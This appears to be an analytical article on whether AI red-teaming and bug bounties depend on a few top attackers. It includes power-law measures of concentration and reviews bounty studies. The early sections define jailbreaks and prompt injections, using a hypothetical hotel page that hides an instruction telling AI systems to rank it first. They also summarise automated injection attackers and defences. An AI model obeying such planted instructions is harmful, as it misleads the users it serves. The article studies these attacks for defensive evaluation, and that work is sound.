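# How much AI red-teaming depends on a small number of top attackers

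## What red-teaming covers and how concentration is measured

Red-teaming means testing a system by having people or programs attack it with permission. AI developers use it to learn how a determined user or outsider could misuse their models, and government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute also take part. The attackers may be employees, contractors, invited specialists or members of the public competing for prizes. Some are much better at it than others, and if a few attackers find most of the serious flaws, a test without them can pass an unsafe model.

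*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of AI red-teaming as structured testing to identify flaws, usually in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation. It adds that the field lacks consensus on the scope and structure of red-teaming and on how to assess the outcome. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, emphasizes imitating real attacks against a whole product, whereas a benchmark only scores the model on a fixed set of questions.

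A harmless example comes from the 2024 DEF CON hacker convention, where organisers paid participants to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model. One participant, who wrote about the exercise for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, asked OLMo to summarise a non-existent Nevada bill on "AI Sanitation". OLMo produced a summary with a bill number. After 20 such prompts, the organisers accepted the flaw as a general one and updated the model's documentation with a warning about professional advice.

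Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two common kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it should refuse. For example, a publisher might set up a chatbot to discuss its novels without revealing the endings, and a reader might extract an ending by disguising the request as another task. A prompt injection is a set of instructions, planted in material that a model reads, that makes the model act against its user or operator. For example, a hotel might hide a line on its web page telling AI systems to rank it first, and an assistant comparing hotels for a traveller might then do so. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which the attacker works against the user.

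A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws. For example, an online shop might pay a customer who reports that its checkout still accepts expired discount codes. People who report flaws this way are called researchers, whatever their day job. Software companies have used bounties for years, and AI developers now use them too. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists programs at Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) reviewed the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 40% ran a bounty, but only 18% mentioned AI flaws.

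### Coverage and attack success rate

The usual score for a red-teaming exercise is the attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Coverage is the share of the distinct ways to break a system that the exercise has found. Repeating a successful attack adds to the count of successes without increasing coverage.

A hypothetical example shows how much success rate and coverage can differ. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses a catalogue of 34 prompt-injection techniques. Suppose a tester runs one of them 1,000 times and it always works. The success rate is 100%, but the coverage is one technique in 34, or 3%. A second tester tries each of the 34 techniques 30 times and succeeds once with each of 17 techniques. That is 17 successes in 1,020 attempts, a success rate under 2%, but the coverage is 50%. The second tester has found many more weaknesses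 to fix, despite the much lower success rate.

Real experiments show a milder version. He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, built an automated attacker for AI agents, which are models that read mail, browse and act through software tools. One component of the attacker works on weaknesses it already has reason to suspect and another searches for new ones. Running alone, the first component succeeded in 45.5% of its tests and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. The searching component succeeded in only 40.0% and found 81. (He and colleagues counted a vulnerability as distinct if it was a new combination of harmful outcome, injection method and place where the text was planted.)

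The choice of measure can also change which defence looks best. In the same experiments, a filter called PI-Guard cut the attack success rate on one benchmark from 52.4% to 42.0%. MELON, which reruns the agent with parts of its input masked to find actions that do not depend on the user's task, cut it only to 51.0%. But Damianakis and Psounis note that MELON removed more of the distinct vulnerabilities, 18.8% compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard.

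Damianakis and Psounis use an inequality to argue for coverage. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which a model survives a best-effort attacker who uses only techniques of class c. One working technique is enough to break the model, so its robustness is the minimum of R(c) over all classes. The minimum over only the tested classes is always at least as high, and it overstates robustness when the test omits the class the model is least robust to. In one case they cite, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash survived an adaptive attack, one that changes in response to how the defence behaves, in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker was restricted to one kind of injection, the model survived in 36%. The less restricted attacker did worse, presumably because it never pursued that technique far enough.

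Coverage is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the ways to break a language model. In practice, it is measured as a share of somebody's catalogue, which leaves out any trick the catalogue lacks. He et al. avoid this problem by reporting counts instead of shares, but counts also leave out whatever everyone missed.

Red-teaming reveals only the weaknesses its testers can find, which matters for safety because an attacker needs only one that they missed. If a system has 20 weaknesses and the testers find 19, the developer can repair all 19 and see every known attack fail, but an attacker who finds the twentieth can still break the system. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should be judged by how well it withstands the strongest possible attacker. They also mention in passing that human testers are not all equally strong, but how much they differ has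 to be measured.

### The top share and the tail exponent

The simplest measure is the top share, the fraction of all finds made by a stated fraction of participants. Anyone with a list of names and counts can compute it. To compare groups of different sizes it helps to fit a curve to the counts, and the usual candidate is a power law. Write X for the number of finds by a randomly chosen participant. In a power-law tail,

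P(X > x) ∝ x^(−g)

where g is the tail exponent. It says how quickly very productive finders become rare. With g = 1, half as many people exceed 200 finds as exceed 100; with g = 2, a quarter as many do. A lower g therefore means more concentration.

Suppose the law holds exactly from some minimum m upward. This is a pure Pareto distribution, with P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−g), and its top share takes a few lines to derive:

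1. The top fraction p of participants are those above the threshold x at which (x/m)^(−g) = p. Solving for the threshold gives x/m = p^(−1/g).
2. The probability density of X is g·m^g·x^(−g−1). Multiplying by x and integrating from m to infinity gives the average number of finds per participant, g·m/(g − 1).
3. The same integral taken from the threshold upward gives the part that the top group contributes, g·m^g·x^(1−g)/(g − 1).
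4. Dividing the top group's part by the whole leaves (x/m)^(1−g). Substituting the threshold from step 1 gives

S(p) = p^(1 − 1/g)

Newman obtains the same result for the distribution of wealth in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, but his exponent α is that of the density and equals g + 1. Papers use either exponent, so "an exponent of 2.5" may mean g = 2.5 or g = 1.5, which imply very different levels of concentration.

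For an invented case, take a competition in which 1,000 attackers each score at least two successes and g is 1.5. The average is 1.5 × 2 / 0.5 = 6, which makes 6,000 successes in total. The top 1% is ten people, and S(0.01) = 0.01^(1/3), or about 0.215. Those ten account for some 1,290 successes, around 129 each, while the other 990 average fewer than five. Other exponents give other crowds:

| Tail exponent g | Share of top 1% | Share of top 10% | Share of top 20% |
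|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 53% | 73% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 46% | 58% |
| 2 | 10% | 32% | 45% |
| 3 | 5% | 22% | 34% |

The top row is the 80/20 rule, which holds exactly when the exponent is ln 5 / ln 4, according to *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013). The formula breaks down when g is 1 or below, because the average in step 2 becomes infinite. A real group's total is still finite, but it then depends on how much the single most productive person produced. As the group grows, the share of even the top 1% approaches 100%.

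Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, point out that few quantities follow a power law over their whole range. Usually only the tail does, and even there one can rarely rule out that another skewed curve would fit as well. They also tested a popular fitting method, which draws a straight line through the histogram on logarithmic scales. On 10,000 generated numbers with a true g of 1.5, it gave an estimate of about 0.5. The method they recommend estimates g as n / Σ ln(xᵢ/m), for the n people at or above the minimum m, with a standard error of roughly g/√n. For 100 people and g = 1.5, that error is 0.15, and changing g by that much in either direction gives a top 1% share of 16% or 30%. An exponent fitted to a hundred people is therefore a rough guide at best, and it is safer to compute the top share directly where the raw counts are available.

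Who counts as a participant and what counts as a find matter as much as the choice of statistic. If another 4,000 people signed up for the invented competition and found nothing, the same ten winners would go from the top 1% to the top 0.2%, even though the successful attacks were the same. A top share computed from raw successes ranks people by how often they succeeded, so the person ranked first may have repeated one trick, while someone with a single success may have found an attack that nobody else found. "Top attacker" can mean either person, and a developer who wants to cover many kinds of attack should care more about the second.

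### How far the bug bounty analogy goes

Bug bounties have a longer record than AI red-teaming competitions, and in some respects it is reasonable to use that record to understand red-teaming. Both are open searches in which the organiser pays for results, participants decide where to look, and nobody knows how many flaws there are. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public programs on the bounty platform HackerOne. Their theory, which isn't specific to software, is that a crowd is valuable because each researcher brings slightly different skills and habits and so finds bugs that others would not.

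Successful attacks on a language model are harder to count than ordinary software bugs. A software bug will usually appear again if someone repeats the steps, but a language model's output is partly random, so the same input may fail 99 times and work on the hundredth. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects success rates. It re-examines a published comparison in which one jailbreaking method got 392 tries at each request and its rival got one scored output. With a 1% chance per try, the probability of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. The paper also found that sampling 50 responses per request, with no jailbreak, succeeded on 83% of one study's requests against the older model Llama 2 7B Chat. The best jailbreak in that study had a reported success rate of 88%, though success was judged somewhat differently.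 An attacker's long list of successes may therefore reflect the number of attempts as much as skill.

Companies deal with the randomness by setting thresholds. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty that accepts prompt injections only if they work at least half the time. This is a sensible rule for sorting reports, but it excludes attacks that work one time in ten, which would still be useful to a criminal who can try ten times.

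One trick can also work on many tasks. A universal jailbreak works across many requests, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first one to get answers to all five of its biological safety questions. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and made the program ongoing. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes families of prompt injections that carried over between scenarios and between models from different developers. If a trick works on ten tasks and ten models, a competition may record a hundred successes where a bounty would record one report. The top attackers' shares in competitions and bounties are therefore comparable only if someone first groups the successes by trick.

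Weaknesses in AI models can also be harder to repair than software bugs. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) warned that the analogy with software flaws was imperfect, and that a bounty might sometimes have to pay for information about a problem with no ready fix. That warning has held up. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* quotes the view of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection, an old attack on databases, can be. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises security teams to manage it as a residual risk. The difficulty of repair also affects the counts. Once a software bug is fixed, later reports must be about something else, but many attackers can succeed with the same unrepaired weakness in a model.

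These difficulties have shaped what companies will pay for. Piao and colleagues found that 3 of the 11 vendor policies that mentioned jailbreaks treated them as eligible. Meta's policy excludes AI issues that "cannot consistently be reproduced", and OpenAI's excludes those that "cannot be fixed directly". Google's explanation is that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. OpenAI's public safety bounty also excludes jailbreaks and sends them to private campaigns, and participants in its biology program sign non-disclosure agreements. Public bounty records therefore contain very little about who finds jailbreaks, although they contain a great deal about who finds software bugs.

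## How concentrated bug finding is in bug bounties

In the published records of bug bounties, the most productive fifth of researchers usually account for more than half of the bugs. The rest come from many other researchers, most of whom report only one or two.

### How much the top researchers find

The best-known figures come from *Fixing a Hole*, a book chapter by Ellis, Huang and colleagues. Their study, funded by Facebook, covered 61 HackerOne programs over 23 months and Facebook's own program over 45 months. According to *On Bounties and Boffins*, a commentary by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, the 7% of participants with ten or more bugs earned 1,622 bounties and the other 93% earned 2,523. The top 7% therefore earned 39% of the bounties. The top 1% of each dataset, 13 people in all, earned 435, or about 10%.

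Bug finding was more concentrated on Wooyun, a Chinese platform. Researchers there could report flaws in any website, whether or not its owner had agreed, and they worked mostly for prestige. *An exploratory study of white hat behaviors in a web vulnerability disclosure* (Zhao, Grossklags and Chen, 2014) analysed 16,446 reports made by 3,254 people over three and a half years. According to Dark Reading's *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures*, 191 of those people (6%) made about half of the reports, an average of 43 each, while the other 3,063 averaged about three.

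Hata, Guo and Babar, in *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs*, collected the public halls of fame of 82 programs up to August 2015. The top 20% of their 2,504 contributors had 64% of the bounties, and about 60% of contributors had only one. The top 20%'s true share was probably higher, because some programs listed names without counts, so a person with 30 bugs could appear in the data with only one.

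Concentration also varies between software projects. *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?*, by Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues, traced who had reported 4,756 publicly catalogued flaws in four open-source projects up to January 2021. It found 2,193 reporters, some of them organisations. The paper measures concentration by the split at which the share of reports and the share of top reporters add up to 100%. For Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, the split was 78/22, meaning that the top 22% of reporters made 78% of the reports. It was 72/28 for the Linux kernel, 70/30 for the programming language PHP and 59/41 for the Apache web server. The paper's summary that 20% of reporters made "around 80%" of reports therefore fits Mozilla well but Apache badly. Bounties can't be the main cause of the pattern, since at most 2% of the Linux flaws were connected with one.

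The most lopsided case is Open Bug Bounty, a volunteer platform that pays nothing itself. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (Ruohonen and Allodi, 2018) examined 158,794 reports by 703 people. The median person submitted ten reports and 19% submitted only one, but one person submitted over 23,000, more than 14% of the total.

These results use different cut-offs, but the formula for the top share can put them on one scale. If the top fraction p of participants made a share S of the finds, a pure power law would need a tail exponent of

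g = 1 / (1 − ln S / ln p)

For Wooyun, ln 0.5 / ln 0.059 is about 0.24, which gives g = 1.3. The same calculation for the others gives:

| Source | Records | Top group | Share of finds | Implied g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits, on Ellis and colleagues | HackerOne and Facebook | 7% | 39% | 1.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Wooyun | 6% | 50% | 1.3 |
| Hata and colleagues | 82 bounty programs | 20% | 64% | 1.4 |
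| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Mozilla | 22% | 78% | 1.2 |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Linux kernel | 28% | 72% | 1.3 |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | PHP | 30% | 70% | 1.4 |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Apache | 41% | 59% | 2.4 |
| Ruohonen and Allodi | Open Bug Bounty | 0.14% (one person) | 14% | 1.4 |

Apart from Apache, which had the fewest flaws, the exponents fall between 1.2 and 1.5. They only roughly describe the records, which do not follow a pure power law. In the HackerOne and Facebook data, the exponent implied by the top 7%'s share would give the top 1% about 20% of all finds, twice their real share. Alexopoulos and colleagues likewise found that a power law with a cut-off at the top fitted Mozilla best, and Ruohonen and Allodi got a slightly better fit from a log-normal curve, which also falls faster at the extreme. It is therefore risky to estimate how much a few top finders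 found from the share of the top 20%.

### What the top researchers find

People who report many bugs have usually either worked across many programs or know one piece of software very well. In Ellis and colleagues' data, the top 1% submitted bugs to nearly five programs on average. But in the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, only 83 of more than 2,000 reporters had reported flaws in two or more of the four projects.

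Hata and colleagues found that most of the active contributors they studied spread their work over many programs, while a smaller group concentrated on the browsers Chromium and Firefox. In a survey, those who worked across programs said they spent at most half a day on a bug, while those who stuck to one project said they usually spent several days. Only seven people answered, so the result is anecdotal. The difference is plausible, though, because someone who knows a common website flaw can look for it on a hundred sites, while a browser takes longer to learn.

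The most productive researchers do not necessarily find the rarest bugs. Most of the 191 top researchers on Wooyun specialised in SQL injection and cross-site scripting, two common flaws that let an outsider insert commands into a database or a web page. Their finds were slightly more severe on average, but the larger group of other researchers found more of the less common types, such as logic errors, according to Dark Reading. The largest contributor to any one company seemed to account for only 2% to 4% of the reports that company received. Zhao and his co-authors concluded that managers "should not only focus on the top contributors" and should attract as many researchers as possible, according to Campus Technology's *Research Examines Role of White Hat Hacker Community* (2015).

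That comparison shows that a program restricted to the 191 stars would have received a less varied set of reports. It does not show that a typical occasional researcher was better than a typical star at finding rare flaws, because there were 16 times as many occasional researchers as stars.

Many prolific reporters specialise, which is another reason to expect gaps. Alexopoulos and colleagues sorted flaws into six broad categories and looked at reporters with more than 20 reports. For Linux, 13 of these 18 reporters had more than half of their reports in a single category and a mix of flaws that differed significantly from the project's overall mix. For Mozilla, 21 of 49 met both criteria. Most of the Linux specialists concentrated on security measures such as permissions and cryptography, and most of the Mozilla ones on memory errors. A company that hired three prolific people with the same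 speciality would get many bugs but poor coverage of other kinds of flaws.

Ruohonen and Allodi, by contrast, argued that adding more people to Open Bug Bounty was unlikely to increase the volume of reports much, but that losing a few of the most productive would probably cut it sharply. This is compatible with the Wooyun result, because all but 38 of the flaws in their data were cross-site scripting, so extra people could add volume but very little variety.

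### What HackerOne pays its top earners

According to HackerOne (2026), its programs had 92,194 valid reports and paid researchers $89.1 million between July 2025 and June 2026. They paid $81 million the year before.

Press reports in October 2025 gave the $81 million alongside an amount for the top researchers. Red Hot Cyber's *100 bug researchers, $32 million! HackerOne* (2025), for instance, reported that the top 100 collectively earn $31.8 million. That would give the top 100 a 39% share, but only if both amounts cover the same year. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) doesn't make clear whether they do. It attributes the $31.8 million to the "Top 100 all-time earners", which suggests lifetime earnings, but this appears in a review of the past 12 months, and the label on the accompanying figure omits "all-time".

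Other figures make the lifetime reading very unlikely. The same review puts the top ten researchers' earnings at $7.6 million, but six people had passed $1 million in lifetime rewards by the time of HackerOne's *Hacker Powered Security Report 2019* (2019). If $7.6 million were a lifetime total, the other four members of the top ten could have earned at most $1.6 million between them six years later, even though the best-paid researcher of 2024–25 earned $1.08 million in 12 months. As a one-year total, $7.6 million is plausible, at an average of $760,000 each. The top 100's $31.8 million would also be a strangely low share of lifetime rewards, less than 11%, because all-time payouts had passed $300 million by 2023, according to Security Affairs' *HackerOne awarded over $300 million bug hunters*.

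The $31.8 million is therefore probably one year's earnings, either for that year's top 100 earners or for the 100 people with the highest lifetime earnings. In the second case, that year's top 100 must have earned at least as much. Their share is reasonably estimated at 39% and may be higher. The estimate would be too high if the earnings include other paid work on the platform, such as commissioned security tests.

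It is harder to know what fraction of researchers those 100 people are. HackerOne gives average earnings of $39,500 over 12 months. Dividing $81 million by this gives about 2,050 people, which would make the top 100 about 5% of them. But HackerOne's median is $13,800, more than 12 times its average bounty of $1,090, while most of the contributors that Hata and colleagues counted had only ever received one bounty. Both of HackerOne's earnings figures therefore probably leave out small earners. If so, the top 100 would be well under 5% of everyone paid.

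Ranking researchers by earnings also gives a different order than ranking them by bug count, because programs pay more for severe flaws. In crypto and blockchain programs, HackerOne's median bounty was $60,000 for a critical flaw and $500 for a low-severity one, a ratio of 120, compared with 20 in telecommunications. Ten programs paid $21.6 million, or 27% of the total, so a researcher may rank high in earnings partly because they chose to work for a program that spends heavily.

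Payout data also excludes bugs that nobody paid for. In a conference transcript from the FTC (2016), the US consumer protection agency, Jens Grossklags says that about a third of the HackerOne programs he and his co-authors studied paid no bounties but received 20% of all contributions.

### Skill, hours and software

A person can find more bugs by being better at it or by spending more time on it. Ellis and colleagues suggested that top researchers might have more raw talent, might have improved with practice, or might be professionals among hobbyists. They could not distinguish between these explanations with their data.

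HackerOne's survey of more than 1,820 researchers can be used to estimate roughly how concentrated bug finding would be if researchers differed only in the hours they worked. In the 2025 results, 22% said they spent 40 or more hours a week on hacking, 7% spent 30–39, 15% spent 20–29, 21% spent 10–19, 31% spent 1–9 and 4% spent less than one. Taking the middle of each band, and 45 hours for the highest, the average is 20.6 hours a week. The busiest fifth account for 0.2 × 45 = 9 of those 20.6 hours, so if everyone found bugs at the same rate per hour, they would find 44% of the bugs.

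In Hata and colleagues' data, the top fifth actually had 64%. Unequal hours could therefore explain much of the concentration, but probably not all of it. The remaining 20 percentage points also reflect factors other than skill. People stay active for different lengths of time, which widens the gap in total hours, and luck matters when most people have only one or two finds. The survey also took place ten years after Hata and colleagues collected their data, and keen researchers may have been more likely to answer it.

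Automated tools make working hours harder to interpret. The top person on Open Bug Bounty averaged more than 20 reports a day, and Ruohonen and Allodi concluded that the platform's volume could not have come from inspecting websites by hand. Building a good scanner takes skill, but using it to find a thousand more bugs may take little extra skill or working time. One project specialist told Hata and colleagues that finding a bug took "a few hours of my time, but days or weeks of computer time".

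HackerOne (2025) counted more than 560 valid reports from fully autonomous agents that year, still under 1% of the total. But 67% of the researchers it surveyed used AI or automation to speed up their work, so a report under a person's name may have relied heavily on these tools.

### What the records leave out

Many bounty programs are private, so only invited researchers can take part and outsiders cannot see the results. In 2015, HackerOne hosted programs for hundreds of organisations, but only 99 were public, according to Penn State's *IST researchers aim to help companies fortify cyber defenses*. The number of public programs on bug bounty platforms had passed 200 by July 2019, according to Walshe and Simpson's *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*. Companies tend to invite researchers with a good record, so top researchers probably make a disproportionate share of the private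 finds, and the public data would then understate how much they find.

The halls of fame and payment data also leave out most failures, because they contain only people with at least one accepted bug. Trail of Bits notes that HackerOne advertised 300,000 registered users, many of whom never found anything, while the two datasets of Ellis and colleagues contain roughly 1,300 paid participants. Trail of Bits adds that only 4% to 5% of the bugs submitted to the public programs of Google, Facebook and GitHub qualified for payment. Counting everyone who tried would raise the measured concentration.

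Shared accounts make bug finding look more concentrated than it is, because they count several people as one. In the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, only iDefense reported flaws in all four projects, but iDefense was a bounty program and probably passed on the work of many researchers. Trail of Bits suspects that some top bounty accounts belong to teams.

Duplicates are a more serious problem for measuring how much a program depends on its top researchers. Programs generally pay only for the first valid report of a bug, so the person who finds it second gets no credit. If two researchers can each find the same 100 bugs but one is always an hour faster, the record shows 100 finds for the faster one and none for the other. If the faster one left, the company would still learn about all 100 bugs, an hour later. Without the second researcher, the record of paid finds would look the same,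 but the company would lose all 100 bugs if the faster one left. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) make the related point that the number of reports is a poor measure of security benefit unless one also knows how likely others were to discover the same flaws.

This gap in the data weakens the best-known practical argument based on concentration. Ellis and colleagues proposed that companies attract the top bug finders with invitation-only programs, prices that rise with each valid report, and grants paid even if no bug is found. Trail of Bits, which sells consulting, replied that this hardly differs from hiring a consulting firm, which gives the company more control. It also argued that bounties paid too little to keep the best people, since the top 1% in the HackerOne data earned only about $16,500 a year on average. That second argument is out of date, given what the top ten earned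 in 2024–25.

People outside the top 7% earned 2,523 bounties, 61% of the total. Hiring the top group instead of offering bounties would replace those finds only if its members could have found the same bugs with more time. Perhaps they could, since the top six people on HackerOne averaged 27 bugs over 23 months across several programs, and a full-time contract would let them look much harder at one. But the specialisation in the Mozilla and Linux records suggests that they would miss some. To find out, a company would have to keep duplicate reports, or have several people attack the same target without seeing each other's results.

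## Diminishing returns, turnover and what new researchers add

Most people in a bounty program stop after one or two finds, and it is hard to tell whether they run out of ideas or leave for something better. The reason matters to a company that hopes to replace a crowd with a few top researchers.

### How quickly the finds dry up

Maillart and colleagues collected the dated rewards that 35 HackerOne programs had paid up to February 2016, and fitted several power laws to them.

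The number of bugs found in a program grows as h^1.10, where h is the number of researchers taking part. A program with twice as many researchers therefore has 2.14 times as many bugs found, and one with ten times as many researchers has 12.6 times as many. The average researcher in a large program earned slightly more rewards than the average researcher in a small one. If extra researchers mostly repeated each other's finds, the exponent would be well below 1.

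The second describes how unequal the researchers are within a program. Its tail exponent of 1.63 would give the top 1% about 17% of the finds and the top 20% about 54%. Finds are somewhat more concentrated in bounty records that combine many programs, probably because top researchers gain some of their lead by working on several programs at once. The curve also has a ceiling, which Maillart and colleagues give as about 40 bounties per person in their text but about 400 in a figure caption.

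With this exponent, a larger crowd depends less on its best member. In a power-law sample of h people, the highest individual count grows roughly as h^(1/1.63), or h^0.61. With ten times as many researchers, the top person's count would rise about fourfold and the total 12.6-fold, so the top person's share would fall by two-thirds.

For the third curve, Maillart and colleagues numbered each researcher's bugs in a program and counted how often a k-th bug appeared. The frequency falls as k^(−1.85). For every 1,000 researchers who find a first bug, about 277 find a second, 51 a fifth and 14 a tenth. Later bugs pay better, so they multiplied this frequency by the researcher's cumulative reward to get a rough expected payoff. They then repeated the calculation for researchers' finds across all 35 programs:

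| | Within one program | Across all programs |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of a k-th bug | k^(−1.85) | k^(−1.05) |
| Cumulative reward after k bugs | k^1.40 | k^1.24 |
| Product of the two | k^(−0.45) | k^0.19 |
| Change in the product when k doubles | −27% | +14% |

Researchers' payoff falls if they stay in one program and rises slowly if they move between programs, so they have a financial reason to spread their work.

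After a program launches, its weekly discoveries fall slowly, as t^(−0.4) with t in weeks. A typical program therefore receives about 40% as many bugs in its tenth week as in its first, and about 21% as many after a year. Not every program followed this pattern. Twitter's rate stayed almost constant, and VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after launch.

Maillart and colleagues interpret the k^(−1.85) curve as evidence that each person has a limited capacity to find bugs in one piece of software. But the curve combines data from different people. It implies that a researcher with one bug has a 28% chance of finding a second, while a researcher with ten has an 84% chance, or (10/11)^1.85, of finding an eleventh. If everyone started with the same ability and found each bug harder than the last, the chance of another find would instead fall as the count rose.

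A mixture of many casual researchers and a few committed or skilled ones would produce the observed pattern. Each person's returns may still diminish, but differences between people hide the decline. Measuring it directly would require knowing how long each person spent on each bug, and Maillart and colleagues had no data on time or other resources spent. Someone who has already found ten bugs in a program is likely to find another, so for a company deciding whom to keep, the curve implies almost the opposite of its usual reading.

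### Why a different tester helps

The theory behind Maillart and colleagues' interpretation comes from Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, who developed it in 1995–96 to explain why large software systems improve so slowly under testing. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose a bug affects a fraction E of the inputs that a tester might try. Its chance of surviving t random tests is e^(−Et), which soon becomes tiny if E is large.
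2. A large system has bugs with very different values of E. Testing quickly removes the ones that many inputs trigger and leaves the ones that few inputs trigger.
3. Added up over all the bugs, the chance that the next test reveals one is about a/t, where a is a constant that depends on the software's initial quality and on how much of it the tests reach.
4. The number of bugs found between test t₁ and test t₂ is therefore about a·ln(t₂/t₁). Each doubling of the number of tests finds the same number of bugs.

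For example, if a is 10, a tester finds about seven bugs between the 100th and 200th tests, since 10 × ln 2 is 6.9. After 1,000 tests, the same tester needs another 1,000 to find about seven more. A second tester who works on a different but equally buggy part of the software finds about seven bugs between their own 100th and 200th tests.

Brady and colleagues conclude that having testers work in parallel is often more economical than having them work one after another. In their experience, when a team hands over "tested" software, the next tester often finds important bugs quite quickly. Maillart and colleagues apply this idea to bug bounties, treating each researcher as a slightly different environment for the software.

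How much a second person adds depends on how different their tests are. If two people would try the same inputs, they share one curve of diminishing returns, and the second adds about as much as the first would by working longer. One person can also start a new curve by learning a new technique. Maillart and colleagues assume that people cannot easily change their skills and mindset. But when Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 researchers for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, half said that learning was an integral part of the work. One had taught himself GraphQL, a language for requesting data, to find a bug.

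### Whether to recruit or retain

Maillart and colleagues recommend that programs put their resources into recruiting new researchers rather than into keeping those who have already done well. They criticise Uber for designing its 2016 program partly to identify and hire security experts. In their view, researchers are complements, because each finds bugs the others would miss, but Uber treated them as substitutes, as if employing one good researcher would save paying many others. They also warn that a program known as a route to a job may put off people who don't expect an offer.

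The exponent of 1.10 is weak support for this advice because it comes from comparing different programs. A popular product is likely to attract more researchers and also to have more code, with more bugs in it. Badly written software may also attract more researchers because its bugs are easy to find. In either case, programs with more researchers would have higher bug counts even if recruiting another hundred people to a given program added very little.

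Like other payment records, the data also seem to include only people who earned a reward. If so, every researcher counted adds at least one bug to the total, which pushes the exponent towards 1. A recruitment drive, by contrast, would bring in many people who find nothing.

Larger crowds also take more work to manage. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, note that public programs on HackerOne engage 3.5 times as many researchers as private ones but receive about ten times as many invalid reports. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a theoretical analysis of when bounties benefit a company, finds that more participants can make a bounty less attractive to the company offering it. But its model has only one vulnerability, so it leaves out the variety of finds that Maillart and colleagues expect from a crowd.

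A better test would change one thing about an existing program and then look at who took part and what they found. Google did roughly this in 2024.

### Google's 2024 reward increase

In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bounty program, which had barely changed since 2013. The maximum for flaws in its most sensitive services, which it calls Tier 0, went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards in the lowest tier stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), whose authors all have Google affiliations, compares the bugs reported before and after the change. It covers 957 distinct bugs from 487 researchers between January 2023 and December 2024.

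The program received an average of 35.4 bugs a month before the reward increase and 48.3 after it, a rise of 37%. In two other Google programs, whose rewards did not change, the rise was 11%. It is less certain that the higher rewards caused the difference. When Wang and colleagues tested for a sudden jump in July, they estimated ten extra bugs a month, with a 95% interval from −8 to 28.

When Wang and colleagues left out bugs in Google's cloud products, which had made up about 40% of the total, the overall rise also disappeared, but the increase in the most valuable bugs remained. Google launched a separate cloud program that October, and the publicity may have drawn people in. In December it also offered a large grant to some of the top researchers in the main program, which distracted them from ordinary bug hunting.

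They summarise the response to the new rewards with elasticities, each the percentage change in bugs per month divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. With an elasticity of 0.2, for example, doubling the average reward would bring in 20% more bugs per month.

| Type of bug | Change in bugs per month | Change in average reward | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
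| All | +37% | +177% | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | +55% | +230% | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit (exceptional reports) | +211% | +157% | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Tier 0 (most sensitive services) | about +900% | about +125% | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The intervals for the last two rows are very wide because these bugs are rare. The other results imply that Google received only about six Tier 0 bugs in the 18 months before the increase and about 20 in the six months after it. The estimate of 7.24 is therefore a poor guide to the effect of another increase, although its whole interval is well above the one for all bugs. The interval for high-merit bugs includes values below 1, so the response may have been less than proportional.

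The number of people submitting their first report each month stayed about the same, so the extra bugs did not come from more new people joining. But the newcomers after the increase included a small group who found many more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. The difference did not depend on one exceptional person, and nobody in the group had moved over from another Google program.

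Researchers who already knew the program changed what they looked for. They contributed more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs, while bugs in Google's ordinary applications (Tier 2) fell from about 29% of the total to about 14%. Presumably, some veterans could have found the more valuable bugs earlier but had not thought them worth the effort.

Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing professional researchers, who earn much of their income from bug hunting, from incidental ones, who do it as a hobby or come across a bug while using a product. Incidental researchers need a reward large enough to make writing a report worthwhile, but increasing it further makes little difference to them. Professionals compare what different targets pay. This explanation fits the results well, but it is inferred from researchers' output, because the data don't include their jobs. The productive newcomers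 may have been more skilled than earlier ones, worked harder because the rewards were higher, or come from other companies' programs.

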